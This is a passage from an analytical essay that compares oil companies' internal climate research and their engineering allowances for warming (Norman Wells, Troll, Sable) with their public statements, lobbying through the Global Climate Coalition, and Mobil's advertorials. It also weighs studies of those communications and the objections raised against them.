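By Lonergan's own account, though, the report disappointed Imperial's managers, who had wanted to know what to do. He remembered one engineer asking him to "tell me what impact this is going to have on permafrost" at Norman Wells and along the pipelines. Climate models of the period could not predict that. Their regional results were weak, as Imperial acknowledged in its own paper, and an engineer designing a foundation needs to know the ground temperature several metres below a particular building. Lonergan's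 study shows that Imperial cared enough to pay for an answer, but it is poor evidence that the company knew at the time what to build.

Derick Nixon, a geotechnical engineer on Croasdale's team, studied how warming would affect the frozen ground under buildings and pipelines. He concluded from historical temperature records that Norman Wells could warm by about 0.2 degrees a year. In a 1991 conference paper, he warned that recently completed northern structures "do not have any allowance for climatic warming" and could settle significantly as a result.

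Nixon's article *Effect of Climatic Warming on Pile Creep in Permafrost* (1990) explains one way warming can affect Arctic buildings. Many of them stand on piles, long posts set into the frozen soil. Under a steady load, a pile creeps, or sinks very slowly, at a rate that depends on how cold the ground is. Nixon calculated how surface warming would spread down through the soil around a pile and how the pile would then move over the long term. The effect could be most pronounced where the permafrost was already fairly warm and patchy.

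At Nixon's steep rate of 0.2 degrees a year, Norman Wells would have warmed by 5 degrees in 25 years. The Los Angeles Times gives a warming of 3.6 degrees, apparently Fahrenheit, for the central Northwest Territories over roughly a century. Nixon's figure is more useful for testing what the foundations could withstand than as a forecast.

Nixon also said that Imperial did not commission the study and that he did it in his spare time. It was therefore not a company assessment. But he told the newspaper that the company "was certainly aware" of the work and of what it could mean for its buildings.

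He had warned about a warming climate, and engineers had allowed for thaw from other causes. Nixon and Burgess reported in *Norman Wells pipeline settlement and uplift movements* (1999) that the pipeline's designers had planned for up to 0.8 metres of settlement from thawing soil. By the late 1990s, the pipeline had sunk nearly that much in some places without excessive strain.

Flannery's remark about routine maintenance, which may well be true, is the only description of what the company did next. If it is true, an archive would contain no record of a decision, because a crew re-levels a sinking support the same way whether the climate or the building's own heat thawed the ground.

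### Shell's confidential report and the Troll platform

Shell's staff in The Hague produced a broader study than any of Imperial's. *The Greenhouse Effect* (Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues, 1988) reviewed the published science for the company's environmental committee. The six-member working group finished in April 1986, but Shell did not issue the confidential report internally until May 1988, so its contents were two years old when most of its readers saw it.

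Shell's confidential 1988 report "The Greenhouse Effect" found "reasonable scientific agreement" that more greenhouse gases would warm the earth, but no consensus about how much. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably double in the third quarter of the twenty-first century, raising the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.3°C, and other gases could amplify the warming. The report calculated that the fuels Shell sold produced 4% of the carbon dioxide from combustion worldwide.

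Jacobs and colleagues reported that 3°C of warming would raise sea level by 60 to 70 centimetres. About half would come from melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica and the rest from sea water expanding as it warmed. Like Revelle, they mentioned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might later break up. They listed platforms, harbours, refineries and depots among the facilities that a rising sea could affect, "with an uncertain magnitude". The cost of defending them would depend on local conditions, including how much protection against extreme storms and floods people demanded.

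For Shell's own companies, the group assumed a sea-level rise of less than one metre and saw "little need to consider changes in the location of Shell installations". It expected the sea to rise too slowly to matter within the period it had chosen.

The group did not recommend immediate measures against warming either. It thought research should move towards energy and policy choices, and that the energy industry should work out its part in dealing with the problem, though not carry the main burden. But it also wrote that scientists expected to detect the warming around the end of the century, and that by then "it could be too late to take effective countermeasures".

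In 1989, a year after the report went out, Shell announced it would add a metre or two to the Troll platform because of rising seas. Readers of both documents may wonder why the company would spend money on a problem its experts had told it not to worry about.

Most of the conflict comes from comparing two different decisions. Jacobs and colleagues were discussing whether to move installations, while Troll's engineers were deciding how high to build a new one. Adding height during design costs far less than raising an installation already at sea. A refinery manager with no reason to relocate could still want a higher dike, and Jacobs and colleagues listed higher dikes among the ways people might adapt.

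The two groups were probably also thinking about different periods. Troll was designed to last 70 years, until about 2065, which is within the quarter-century when the report predicted carbon dioxide would double. Most equipment that Shell owned in 1986 would be scrap by then.

Events between the two dates may also have mattered. Phillips had not yet raised the sinking decks at Ekofisk when the working group finished. The report came from a group in The Hague, while Norske Shell ran the construction of Troll. No known document shows that Troll's designers used the report.

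Shell's engineers added a margin of a metre or two, more than the sea-level rise the company's working group had assumed. Mobil's engineers also exceeded their company's internal estimate when they added half a metre at Sable.

### What Exxon's board heard in February 1989

On 22 February 1989, Exxon manager Duane Levine gave the company's directors a talk on climate change. His script, *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (Levine 1989), is the best record of what they learned about the subject. He began by telling them that the greenhouse effect was real and that life depended on it. The dispute was about an enhanced effect due to human activity. Levine said that some people had rushed to declare that science had demonstrated this enhanced effect, and added, "I do not believe such is the case."

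Levine then reported that carbon dioxide had risen from about 270 parts per million in the mid-1800s to about 345, and that fossil fuels had contributed most of the increase. The average temperature had risen by about half a degree Celsius in a century, but not as the models predicted, because the world had cooled between the 1930s and the 1970s. The three warmest years on record had all come in the 1980s. Levine said that if that trend continued, it could mean the enhanced greenhouse effect was at last becoming detectable.

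The projections Levine showed came from the National Research Council's 1983 report. He described them as "consensus predictions": warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled carbon dioxide, two to three times as much near the poles, and a sea-level rise of 70 centimetres over the next hundred years. The sea-level figure is Revelle's, and Levine told the directors that other estimates ran from 30 to 200 centimetres.

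He also showed three energy scenarios from the US Department of Energy, in which carbon dioxide doubled by 2030, 2060 or 2100. He said the middle scenario was close to Exxon's own recent projections, so directors could infer that the energy use the company expected would double carbon dioxide by about 2060.

The rest of the talk was about politics. Levine compared climate change to the depletion of the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible, and he expected a similar push for a climate treaty, perhaps as early as 1992. He listed "perceptions/misconceptions" that Exxon would have to deal with, including the belief that scientists had done enough research. He warned that if people didn't see the need for more, the result could be "premature limitations on fossil fuels".

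Levine recommended that Exxon support efforts to better understand the science, the costs and the political realities, work that would take "years (probably decades)". Meanwhile, the company should back measures with other benefits, such as saving energy, restricting the chemicals that damage ozone, and planting forests. It should adopt further measures when they were "cost effective in the near term". He proposed nothing for Exxon's own platforms or pipelines, although Croasdale's team was studying the Arctic at the time.

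The directors' next known step was to oppose the shareholder's proposal on emissions in 1990. They said their examination of the issue supported the conclusion that "the facts today and the projection of future effects are very unclear". Levine had told them that the size and timing of the effects were uncertain, but also that the data confirmed that greenhouse gases were increasing and that fossil fuels were the leading contributor.

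In written testimony to a US Senate committee, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), Geoffrey Supran treats the talk as part of a scheme to use science against itself. Supran, a University of Miami researcher who studies the industry's climate messages, pairs Levine's phrase "extend the science" with the 1988 memo that advised Exxon to emphasise uncertainty. The two fit together well, since decades of further research would give a company a reason to postpone regulation.

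The testimony also goes beyond what the document supports in places. Supran writes that Exxon privately called 1988 a "critical event" when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about warming, but Levine used the phrase for that year's hot, dry summer. Supran also describes Levine's call for more emphasis on costs as advice on public communications, but Levine listed it among the requirements for "rational responses" to the issue.

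Exxon's defenders can use the same script to argue that the doubt was sincere. Levine was speaking privately to the people who ran the company, and he told them what Exxon would later tell the public. He would have had no need to do so if the uncertainty had been purely a story for outsiders. He was also close to mainstream opinion on the narrow question of whether anyone had yet detected human-caused warming. Shell's working group had written that the effect was not yet detectable, and the IPCC did not announce a human influence on the climate until 1995.

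Whether or not anyone had detected warming by 1989, Exxon's scientists had already told their managers when to expect its detection. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects estimates of when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation, taken from ten internal reports and one published paper written between 1979 and 1985. The middle estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years.

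Exxon's scientists had expected no clear signal by 1989, so the absence of proof that year gave the directors no reason to doubt the projections. Levine's statement of disbelief was a defensible description of the evidence at the time but a weak argument for waiting, and he did not tell the board what the company's researchers had expected.

The script is strong evidence of what the directors heard, including the projected sea-level rise. It is also reasonable evidence that at least one senior adviser thought the case was unproven, but it does not record what any director concluded.

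### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Levine had told the board that the climate models were still unverified. Thirty-four years later, Supran and colleagues checked how Exxon's own models had performed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's researchers for forecasts that gave both a future temperature and the rise in carbon dioxide behind it. They found 16 such projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The other four were outside forecasts that the scientists had passed along.

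Managers certainly saw some of the internal research. In 1982 Exxon's research company circulated a briefing widely among management. It included a graph of expected warming that came from forecasting work for the Corporate Planning Department. The graph appeared again at a company conference two years later.

The researchers digitised the old graphs and laid them over the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. One of their two tests compared the predicted and observed warming per decade. This test is simple, but a good climate model can score badly on it if the guess about how much fuel people would burn was wrong.

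The other test corrects for that by comparing the warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the forcing is 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀), where *C*₀ is the starting concentration and *C* the later one. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7 watts. Suppose a forecaster in the 1980s expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and the temperature to rise by 0.5°C. The forcing is about 1 watt, so the forecast implies roughly 0.5 × 3.7, or 1.85°C, of warming for a doubling. The researchers calculated the same quantity from the observed record and compared the two.

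A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Each projection also received a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming.

| Result | Warming per decade | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent projections, of 16 | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Consistent sets of projections, of 12 | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |
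| Average skill, all 16 | 67% | 67% |
| Average skill, Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
| Average skill, 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

In the second row, all the scenarios in one graph or table count as a single forecast. News reports often give the share of accurate projections as 63% to 83%, a range that comes from these different ways of counting.

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The 18 academic and government projections, which Hausfather and colleagues had assessed in an earlier study, averaged 0.19°C. Exxon's best projection, which Flannery published with the physicist Marty Hoffert in 1985, scored 99% on the first test. Its earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming and did worse on the second test than a forecast of no change.

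A vague forecast passes the consistency test more easily than a precise one. Two of the 12 sets failed on warming per decade, and both were among the only three without error bars. One of them, the 1982 graph, failed only narrowly and scored 82% for skill. The skill scores are therefore the better guide, and by that measure Exxon's scientists did as well as their contemporaries.

The result applies to only part of the dispute about platforms. It covers Exxon before the merger and Exxon Mobil afterwards, so it does not show what Mobil's engineers knew when they wrote the Sable specification. The seven internal memos all date from 1985 or earlier, and the later projections come from published papers. The researchers tested only projections of average global temperature, although at least one of the company's models could also estimate sea level, which matters more to someone setting the height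 of a deck.

Exxon's scientists used energy balance models, which represent the climate far more simply than the general circulation models Croasdale's team took from NASA and the Canadian government. Critics sometimes conflate the two as "Exxon's models".

### Objections to the study

Exxon Mobil spokesman Todd Spitler replied that the company's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". He said its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and available to the public, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*. He also said that those who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions.

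This is a fair answer to the charge that Exxon kept its science secret, since five of the 12 documents in the study were published papers. But making it means accepting the main finding, that the company's scientists knew as much as anyone else, and it doesn't address the contrast between what they knew and what executives told the public.

The company has also accused one of the researchers, the historian Naomi Oreskes, of a "blatant conflict of interest". She had done paid consulting for Sher Edling, a law firm that represents several of the governments suing oil companies. The firm told Scientific American that it had paid her for three and a half hours of work in 2017. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert input to some of the lawsuits and supported campaigns to sell off shares in fossil fuel companies, as their article discloses. These ties matter more for the article's harsher passages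 about motive than for its temperature comparison, which anyone can repeat from the old graphs and the public record.

Exploring the Problem Space (2023), an unsigned blog, objects that models are research tools and do not count as evidence until observations confirm them. Its writer also suspects there may have been other charts that did not fit the argument. Supran and colleagues say they used every relevant internal document that was publicly available, but nobody outside the company can know how many others exist.

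The objection about models is partly right, because no manager in 1985 could have known which forecast would later score 99%. Supran overlooked this in his Senate testimony when he said Exxon "knew" that fossil fuels would heat the planet by 0.20°C every decade. He and his colleagues calculated that average in 2023 from forecasts made over 26 years. Managers in the 1980s had differing estimates with wide margins of error, though all of them showed warming.

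That was still useful information, and engineers routinely plan with less. Several of the company's scientists have given their side, although the blog says they have not. Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide in the air and ocean for Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the company had never tried to steer his team's research. "We have our scientists do good science," he said, "but we have our corporate board not listening." He left after a few years, when Exxon ended his project, so he is a better source on the research than on the board. Levine's script shows that by 1989 the directors had listened to a manager explain the science at length and advise them to support more research.

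## What the companies said and paid for in public

In 1990, a year after Duane Levine's talk, Exxon's directors opposed the shareholder's proposal on emissions, citing "great scientific uncertainties" about the effects of warming. They also criticised "drastic and precipitant proposals" such as those before the United Nations, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The year before, Brian Flannery, Exxon's climate adviser, had written in an internal newsletter that efforts to limit climate change would "alter profoundly the strategic direction of the energy industry" and would affect the company sooner than climate change itself. A company that expects regulation to arrive before sea levels rise has a reason to fight the regulation, whether or not it believes they will rise.

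### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition carried out much of the fight against regulation, campaigning against emission limits from 1989 until it disbanded in 2002. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructed its history from tax filings, archives, testimony and interviews. The coalition began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade group, with 16 organisations meeting once a month. Two years later it had 79 members. It became a separate body in the autumn of 1991 because only recognised nonprofit organisations could take part in the UN's 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro.

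The Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* credits energy companies, mainly from the coal sector, with founding the Global Climate Coalition. On average, electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45% of its listed members, and oil and gas only 15%. However, the American Petroleum Institute, to which all the major oil companies belonged, was a member from the start. William O'Keefe, the institute's executive vice president, had joined the coalition's board by 1993 and later became its chairman. He brought in individual oil companies, including Exxon, Mobil and Shell.

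The manufacturers' association funded the coalition until 1994, and no financial records survive from that period. After that the coalition relied on membership dues, which in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company. Brulle found that its income rose from just over $400,000 in 1994 to $1.7 million in 1997, and that its recorded spending totaled $8.3 million. In September 1997 the coalition and several trade associations set up a separate body, the Global Climate Information Project, to run an advertising campaign against the Kyoto treaty. The campaign cost $13 million, more than the coalition's total recorded spending.

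Dues of a few thousand dollars are weak evidence of what an oil company believed. But membership hurt a company's reputation, and companies could leave. BP left in October 1996. Activists protested against Shell's membership at its annual meeting in May 1997, according to Grist, and Shell left in 1998.

The date Shell joined is less clear. The Los Angeles Times says only that the company had joined "by the mid-1990s", after its announcement about the Troll platform.

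### What the coalition argued

In its first testimony to Congress, in July 1989, the coalition said that the evidence of harm from climate change was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, and that the United States should not act alone. By 1990 it had settled on three arguments, which it repeated for a decade: the science was uncertain, emission cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to take part.

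It commissioned economic studies to support the second argument. The first, in 1989, calculated that cutting emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Brulle reports that Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of the later studies, has since said that they intentionally ignored the costs of failing to act.

O'Keefe told the Los Angeles Times that nobody in the coalition denied global warming, and that members only doubted how well models could project its effects. But in 1992, the day before the IPCC presented an update of its science, the coalition held a press conference at which two well-known critics argued that there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming".

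The coalition's 1995 mission statement addressed sea level rise, the subject of the design allowances. It said there had been "a great deal of speculation about a potential sea level rise" but that most scientists questioned predictions of dangerous melting in Greenland or Antarctica. It added that warmer air might even bring more snow to the poles, making a rise from melting ice caps less likely.

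The mission statement's description of the projections was misleading, because they did not depend on the polar ice caps collapsing. More than half of the rise in Revelle's estimate came from warming sea water and mountain glaciers. The statement mentioned only the most doubtful part of the forecast. Mobil's engineers wrote their half-metre allowance for Sable the following year.

In December 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers finished an internal primer on climate science, which Mobil had helped to write. The advisers examined the theories of the best-known sceptics and concluded that these "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming from greenhouse gases. Brulle describes the primer as treating human-driven climate change as an established fact. The quoted words don't go that far, but they do mean that Mobil had helped to reject the sceptics' case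 in private.

The same month, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. The coalition responded by joining a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that conclusion. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended Santer, and the governments negotiating the climate treaty endorsed the report.

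The coalition had more success in Washington, where it lobbied for a Senate measure against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. President Clinton signed the Kyoto treaty but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001. According to talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June, Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". O'Keefe said he recommended closing the coalition because its members were "taking a lot of heat" for a job they had already done.

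### Mobil's advertisements

Mobil also advertised in its own name. Every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, it bought space on the opinion page of the New York Times for advertorials, paid advertisements written like opinion articles. Most had nothing to do with the climate. Supran and Oreskes collected the climate advertorials in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017) and added more in a 2020 addendum.

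A 1993 advertorial, "Apocalypse no", dismissed predictions of catastrophe as "media hype" and quoted the physicist S. Fred Singer, who said a modest warming "may well be beneficial". In 1995 Mobil ran "The sky is not falling", about nature's power to recover from disasters. In 1996, the year of the Sable specification, another advertorial said that fast international action might not be "needed or even desirable", given what people did and did not know about the effects of climate change.

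The campaign peaked before the Kyoto meeting. Nine of Mobil's advertorials in 1997 expressed doubt about whether climate change was real or human-caused. In the best known, Mobil called the science too uncertain to justify a plan, said that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play", and predicted car-pooling, factory closures and high fuel bills. In another, it asked for more research with the goal of "achieving a consensus view", although the IPCC had published one two years earlier.

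Mobil's foundation had been giving $25,000 a year since 1991 to a Columbia University laboratory that was improving a computer model of the oceans. An internal budget proposal said that models of this kind "will be the basis for regulatory action" and cited the chance for Mobil's scientists to get to know leading experts as a benefit.

The grants and the 1995 primer are stronger evidence against the 1997 advertisement than the Sable specification is, because engineers can allow for a change in a design without predicting it. It is much harder to explain why a company that had helped to reject the sceptics' theories in 1995 told newspaper readers in 1997 that the role of greenhouse gases was unknown. A defender could point out that a technical committee wrote the primer and other people wrote the advertisements. That is quite possible in a large company, and it would make the advertisement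 careless rather than dishonest.

### Lee Raymond's speeches and Exxon's grants

In 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chairman and chief executive, told a meeting of the world's oil executives in Beijing that many people believed global warming was "a rock-solid certainty", and added, "But it's not." He also said it was "highly unlikely" that temperatures in the middle of the 21st century would depend on whether governments acted at once or waited 20 years.

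The second statement, that early action would make no difference by 2050, is odd coming from an oil company that thinks warming may not happen. The IPCC had said much the same about sea level. If Raymond was right, any warming by that date was unavoidable, and anyone building something to last 50 years would have to plan for it.

In 1999 Raymond said that climate projections rested on completely unproven models or, more often, on sheer speculation, according to the Los Angeles Times article on the Arctic. After the merger he went further, writing in a 2000 company report that scientists did not appear to agree about the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. In a 2002 speech in Kuala Lumpur he said Exxon Mobil did not believe anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. A year earlier, an IPCC report had attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human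 activity. Haroon Kheshgi, an Exxon Mobil scientist, helped write its summary.

Exxon Mobil also gave money to organisations that questioned the science. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental campaign group, counted almost $16 million given to at least 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005. Greenpeace put the total at more than $30 million. One recipient, the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, got over $200,000 in 2004 and supported the work of Willie Soon, a prominent climate sceptic.

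The lower total averages about $2 million a year, roughly what the Global Climate Coalition spent in its most expensive year. Organisations may have spent part of their grants on other subjects. The grants began after engineers had designed Troll, Europipe and Sable, so of the four projects they coincide only with Mackenzie.

Alan Jeffers, the company's spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that it had been "speaking publicly about the limits of scientific knowledge". That is a reasonable description of an advertisement about the accuracy of climate models, but it fits less well with Raymond's claim in 2002 that the connection between climate change and fossil fuels was unproven.

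### Counting the doubt

A few damning quotations can misrepresent what a company usually said, so Supran and Oreskes examined whole sets of documents. Exxon Mobil had challenged its critics to "read all of these documents", and the two researchers started from the company's own list of publications. Their 2017 study covered 187 items: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 advertorials from the New York Times.

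They coded each document by its position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, whether it was serious and whether people could solve it. A document could acknowledge each point, doubt it, do both or take no position. One of them coded every document, and both coded a random sample of 36 to check that they agreed. They assigned the same code to passages on the reality and cause of warming 93% of the time.

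Doubt about climate change was reasonable in 1980, so the researchers set cutoff dates. They excused doubt that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that people were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier. The IPCC reached its conclusions on the two questions in those years.

With the filter, 80% of the internal papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused, and 81% of the advertorials expressed doubt about it. News reports usually quote these two figures, but the 80% figure depends heavily on the filter. The table shows the results for the internal papers without the filter.

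| Documents | Taking a position | Acknowledge only | Acknowledge and doubt | Doubt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed articles | 47 of 72 | 39 | 5 | 3 |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| Internal papers, without the filter | 18 of 32 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 3 | 2 | 21 |

Exxon expressed doubt in private as well as in public. Fifteen of the 18 internal papers expressed some doubt, but 14 of the 18 also acknowledged human-caused warming, at least in part. Only 5 of the 26 advertorials did. Supran and Oreskes wrote that the advertorials reflected only the "Doubt" side of a mixed internal discussion. Levine's talk to the board, for example, contained both sides.

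The pattern was similar for the other questions. Of the advertorials that discussed whether climate change was serious, 62% expressed doubt and another 24% took a mixed position. Doubts about whether the problem could be solved appeared in 64% of all the advertorials but only 3% of the peer-reviewed articles. According to the study, a typical scientific article may have had tens or hundreds of readers, while an advertisement in the New York Times could reach millions.

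The study has two weaknesses as evidence of hypocrisy. All but two of the internal papers date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990, whereas the advertorials run from 1989 to 2004, so the comparison is partly between two periods. This does not help the company much, since the evidence for warming grew stronger in between. The more serious weakness is that the internal papers came almost entirely from Exxon, while the advertorials before the merger came from Mobil.

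### Exxon Mobil's objections and the reply

Exxon Mobil used the second weakness to criticise the study. Its vice president for research and development, Swarup (2020), responded in the journal that had published it, in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. According to the summary in Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), Swarup argued that the researchers had created an inconsistency by treating Mobil's advertisements as Exxon's, when the two companies were rivals at the time. Swarup also objected that they had looked at less than 3% of Mobil's advertorials in the newspaper, and that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" the selection. A review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, had also questioned their method.

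Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered each point. They had named the company behind every advertorial. At most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so a study of the subject could use only a small share of them. Exxon Mobil had paid Neuendorf for the review to help defend itself against lawsuits, and Swarup had not disclosed the payment.

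To settle the question of selection, the researchers looked at more advertisements in their addendum. They searched a newspaper archive for advertisements that mentioned either company and words such as "greenhouse" or "Kyoto", which brought the total to 1,448. Eight research assistants discarded the irrelevant ones, and the researchers coded the remaining 267. Between 1989 and 2004, 39 advertorials took a position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, and 28 of them (72%) expressed doubt.

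The authors say that this reinforced their original finding, but the share of advertorials expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. The drop suggests that the first collection leaned slightly towards the worst examples, though the conclusion is still well supported.

The researchers answered the objection that Exxon and Mobil had been separate companies by arguing that Exxon Mobil inherited responsibility for both when they merged. That may be a good answer in court, but it doesn't show what either company believed in 1996. The dates of the advertorials are more useful. From 2000 to 2004, when a single company employed the scientists and bought the advertisements, 12 of the 16 advertorials that took a position expressed doubt (75%). In the years before the merger, 16 of 23 did (70%). Mixing up two firms therefore can't explain the contrast between research and advertising.

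The reply also cited a 1983 status report from Mobil itself, which said that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air might bring 1.7 to 3.3°C of warming. The report noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" about the effects, but said that melting Arctic ice could raise the sea by 15 to 20 feet. (Floating ice barely changes the sea level when it melts. The figure is close to Revelle's for the West Antarctic ice sheet, so the writer may have confused the two.) The report also warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the public became alarmed.

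Mobil's staff therefore had their own account of the risk 13 years before the Sable specification. The account partly fills a gap in the case against Mobil, because the case otherwise relies on Exxon's research. But it is a short status report, much less detailed than the modelling Exxon's scientists were doing in those years.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study. Its authors also went too far in saying that the findings "cannot, in fact, be disproved", because the study rests on judgements about what texts mean. But Swarup did not dispute their coding of any of the 187 documents, which a critic would need to do first.

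### Statements that accepted the problem

Some of the companies' public statements treated climate change as a serious risk. Shell's 1991 film *Climate of Concern* told viewers that waiting for ironclad proof would be irresponsible, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. DeSmog's *Lost Decade* reports that a Shell film about the world's energy choices, released ten years earlier, promoted coal and did not mention the greenhouse effect.

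For two or three years, Shell's public message, including the 1991 film, was consistent with its engineering and internal planning. In October 1989, the same year as the Troll announcement, the company's planners wrote confidential scenarios that described a high-emissions future in which rich countries might cope with a rising sea but poor ones could not build the defences.

A 1994 Shell paper, not marked confidential, said it was "not possible to dismiss the global warming hypothesis as scientifically unsound". But it gave much of its space to sceptics' arguments and advised policymakers to take account of "the weakness in the scientific case". By the mid-1990s, Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition. Shell told DeSmog that it had no unique knowledge of climate change and had documented its position in public for more than 30 years. Its 1991 film *Climate of Concern* supports that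 claim, but makes its later membership of the coalition harder to defend.

Imperial Oil was even more open. In March 1990 it published a discussion paper that called global warming "a complex and potentially serious issue" and said scientists had established the basis of the greenhouse effect decades earlier. The Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com* quotes both statements.

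A second paper followed in April 1991. In it Imperial Oil referred repeatedly to "the threat of climate change" and wrote that "there appears to be emerging scientific consensus". It summarised the IPCC's view that rising greenhouse gases would lead to higher temperatures, with possible effects on farming, forests and low-lying coasts. It also observed that many nations, including Canada, thought the risks of waiting for more research were too great. (The Climate Investigations Center quotes this as "far too great", but the word "far" is not in the paper.)

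Imperial said Canada's response should be "cautious and flexible" and favour steps that made sense anyway, such as saving energy. It did not support strong measures. By its own count, the company emitted 10.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1989, about 2% of the Canadian total from fossil fuels. It calculated that efficiency investments that paid for themselves within five years would reduce its projected emissions by only 6% by 2005.

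Imperial Oil commissioned consultants to study carbon taxes. They found that holding Canada's emissions steady would take a tax of about $55 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would cost the economy $100 billion over 15 years and cut personal incomes by 7% by 2005. Imperial used these results to argue that Canada should not act without its trading partners, particularly the United States.

The Climate Investigations Center sees all this as an attempt to block the Canadian government's plans while appearing to be a thoughtful participant. Imperial did have an interest in showing that emission cuts would be expensive, but in 1990 and 1991 it largely argued about cost without disputing the science. That position was consistent with the work of its engineers in Calgary. The center dates the change in Imperial's public language to 1998, when the company's chairman, Robert Peterson, published an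 article much closer to Exxon's position.

Imperial's papers show that a company under Exxon's control could tell the public about a growing scientific consensus in 1991 and still oppose costly regulation. Exxon's leaders therefore had an honest way to argue against emission limits, but they also chose to dispute the science.

### Three kinds of claim

In many public statements, the companies correctly said that the size of the warming was uncertain, and their own researchers said the same. But it was false to claim that it was also uncertain whether people were warming the climate at all, as Mobil did in 1997 and Raymond did in 2002.

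In other statements, the coalition and Raymond attacked the models as unproven or speculative, the coalition in 1995 over sea level and Raymond in 1999. Exxon Mobil claimed in an August 2000 advertisement that global models "simply don't work at a regional level". This was partly true, as Imperial had found at Norman Wells. But Croasdale's team had relied on global models for its Beaufort Sea forecast, and Exxon's own models had predicted global temperatures well. The advertisements rarely specified which purposes the models were good enough for.

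The third claim was that governments should wait for greater certainty before acting, a judgement about policy that no climate measurement could prove right or wrong. According to DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, the coalition said in its mission statement that the evidence did not support "actions aimed solely at reducing or stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions", though it accepted measures with other economic or environmental benefits. Levine had given Exxon's board similar advice in 1989.

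In a 1998 publication, Exxon argued for waiting to act on global warming, comparing action to buying insurance. Some people thought the world should insure itself just in case, it said, but the Kyoto agreement made the premium high and the benefit was unknown, so "it doesn't seem to be a good time to buy the policy."

This comes closest to directly contradicting the design documents, because an allowance for a higher sea is a form of insurance. But a half-metre allowance cost the owners of a gas platform little and protected their own property, while emission limits would have cost the oil industry a great deal and protected mostly other people. Someone considering only their own interests could consistently pay for the allowance and oppose the limits, regardless of how strongly they believed in global warming.

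### Which statements and designs overlapped

The table pairs each company's design or study with the public statement or activity closest to it in time. A pair counts as overlapping if the company, or one it controlled, disputed the science or urged delay within about a year of the technical work. Sable is the clearest case, because Mobil wrote the specification and ran an advertorial casting doubt on climate science in the same year. Troll does not overlap, because Shell announced the design change before it joined the coalition and released its film two years after the announcement.

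| Company | Design or study | Nearest public statement or activity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 1989: announces a higher deck for Troll | 1991: *Climate of Concern* warns against waiting for proof | No, except indirectly through the American Petroleum Institute |
| Exxon | 1989: Levine briefs the board on warming and sea level | 1990: board cites "great scientific uncertainties" | Yes, though Levine had also stressed uncertainty |
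| Imperial | 1991: Croasdale and Nixon present research on Arctic warming | 1991: discussion paper describes an emerging consensus | Partly: Imperial accepted the science but urged caution |
| Exxon | 1994: part-owner of Europipe, designed for possible stronger storms | Member of the Global Climate Coalition from 1992 | Yes |
| Shell | 1994: part-owner of Europipe | 1994: paper on "the weakness in the scientific case"; in the coalition by the mid-1990s | Probably; the date of joining is uncertain |
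| Mobil | 1996: half-metre allowance for Sable | 1996: advertorial questions the need for fast action; 1997: advertisement before Kyoto | Yes |
| Exxon Mobil, through Imperial | Early 2000s: warming included in the Mackenzie calculations | 2002: Raymond disputes the link with fossil fuels; grants continue to 2005 | Yes, but in an affiliate with its own engineers |

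## Where the same companies did not prepare, and what courts made of it

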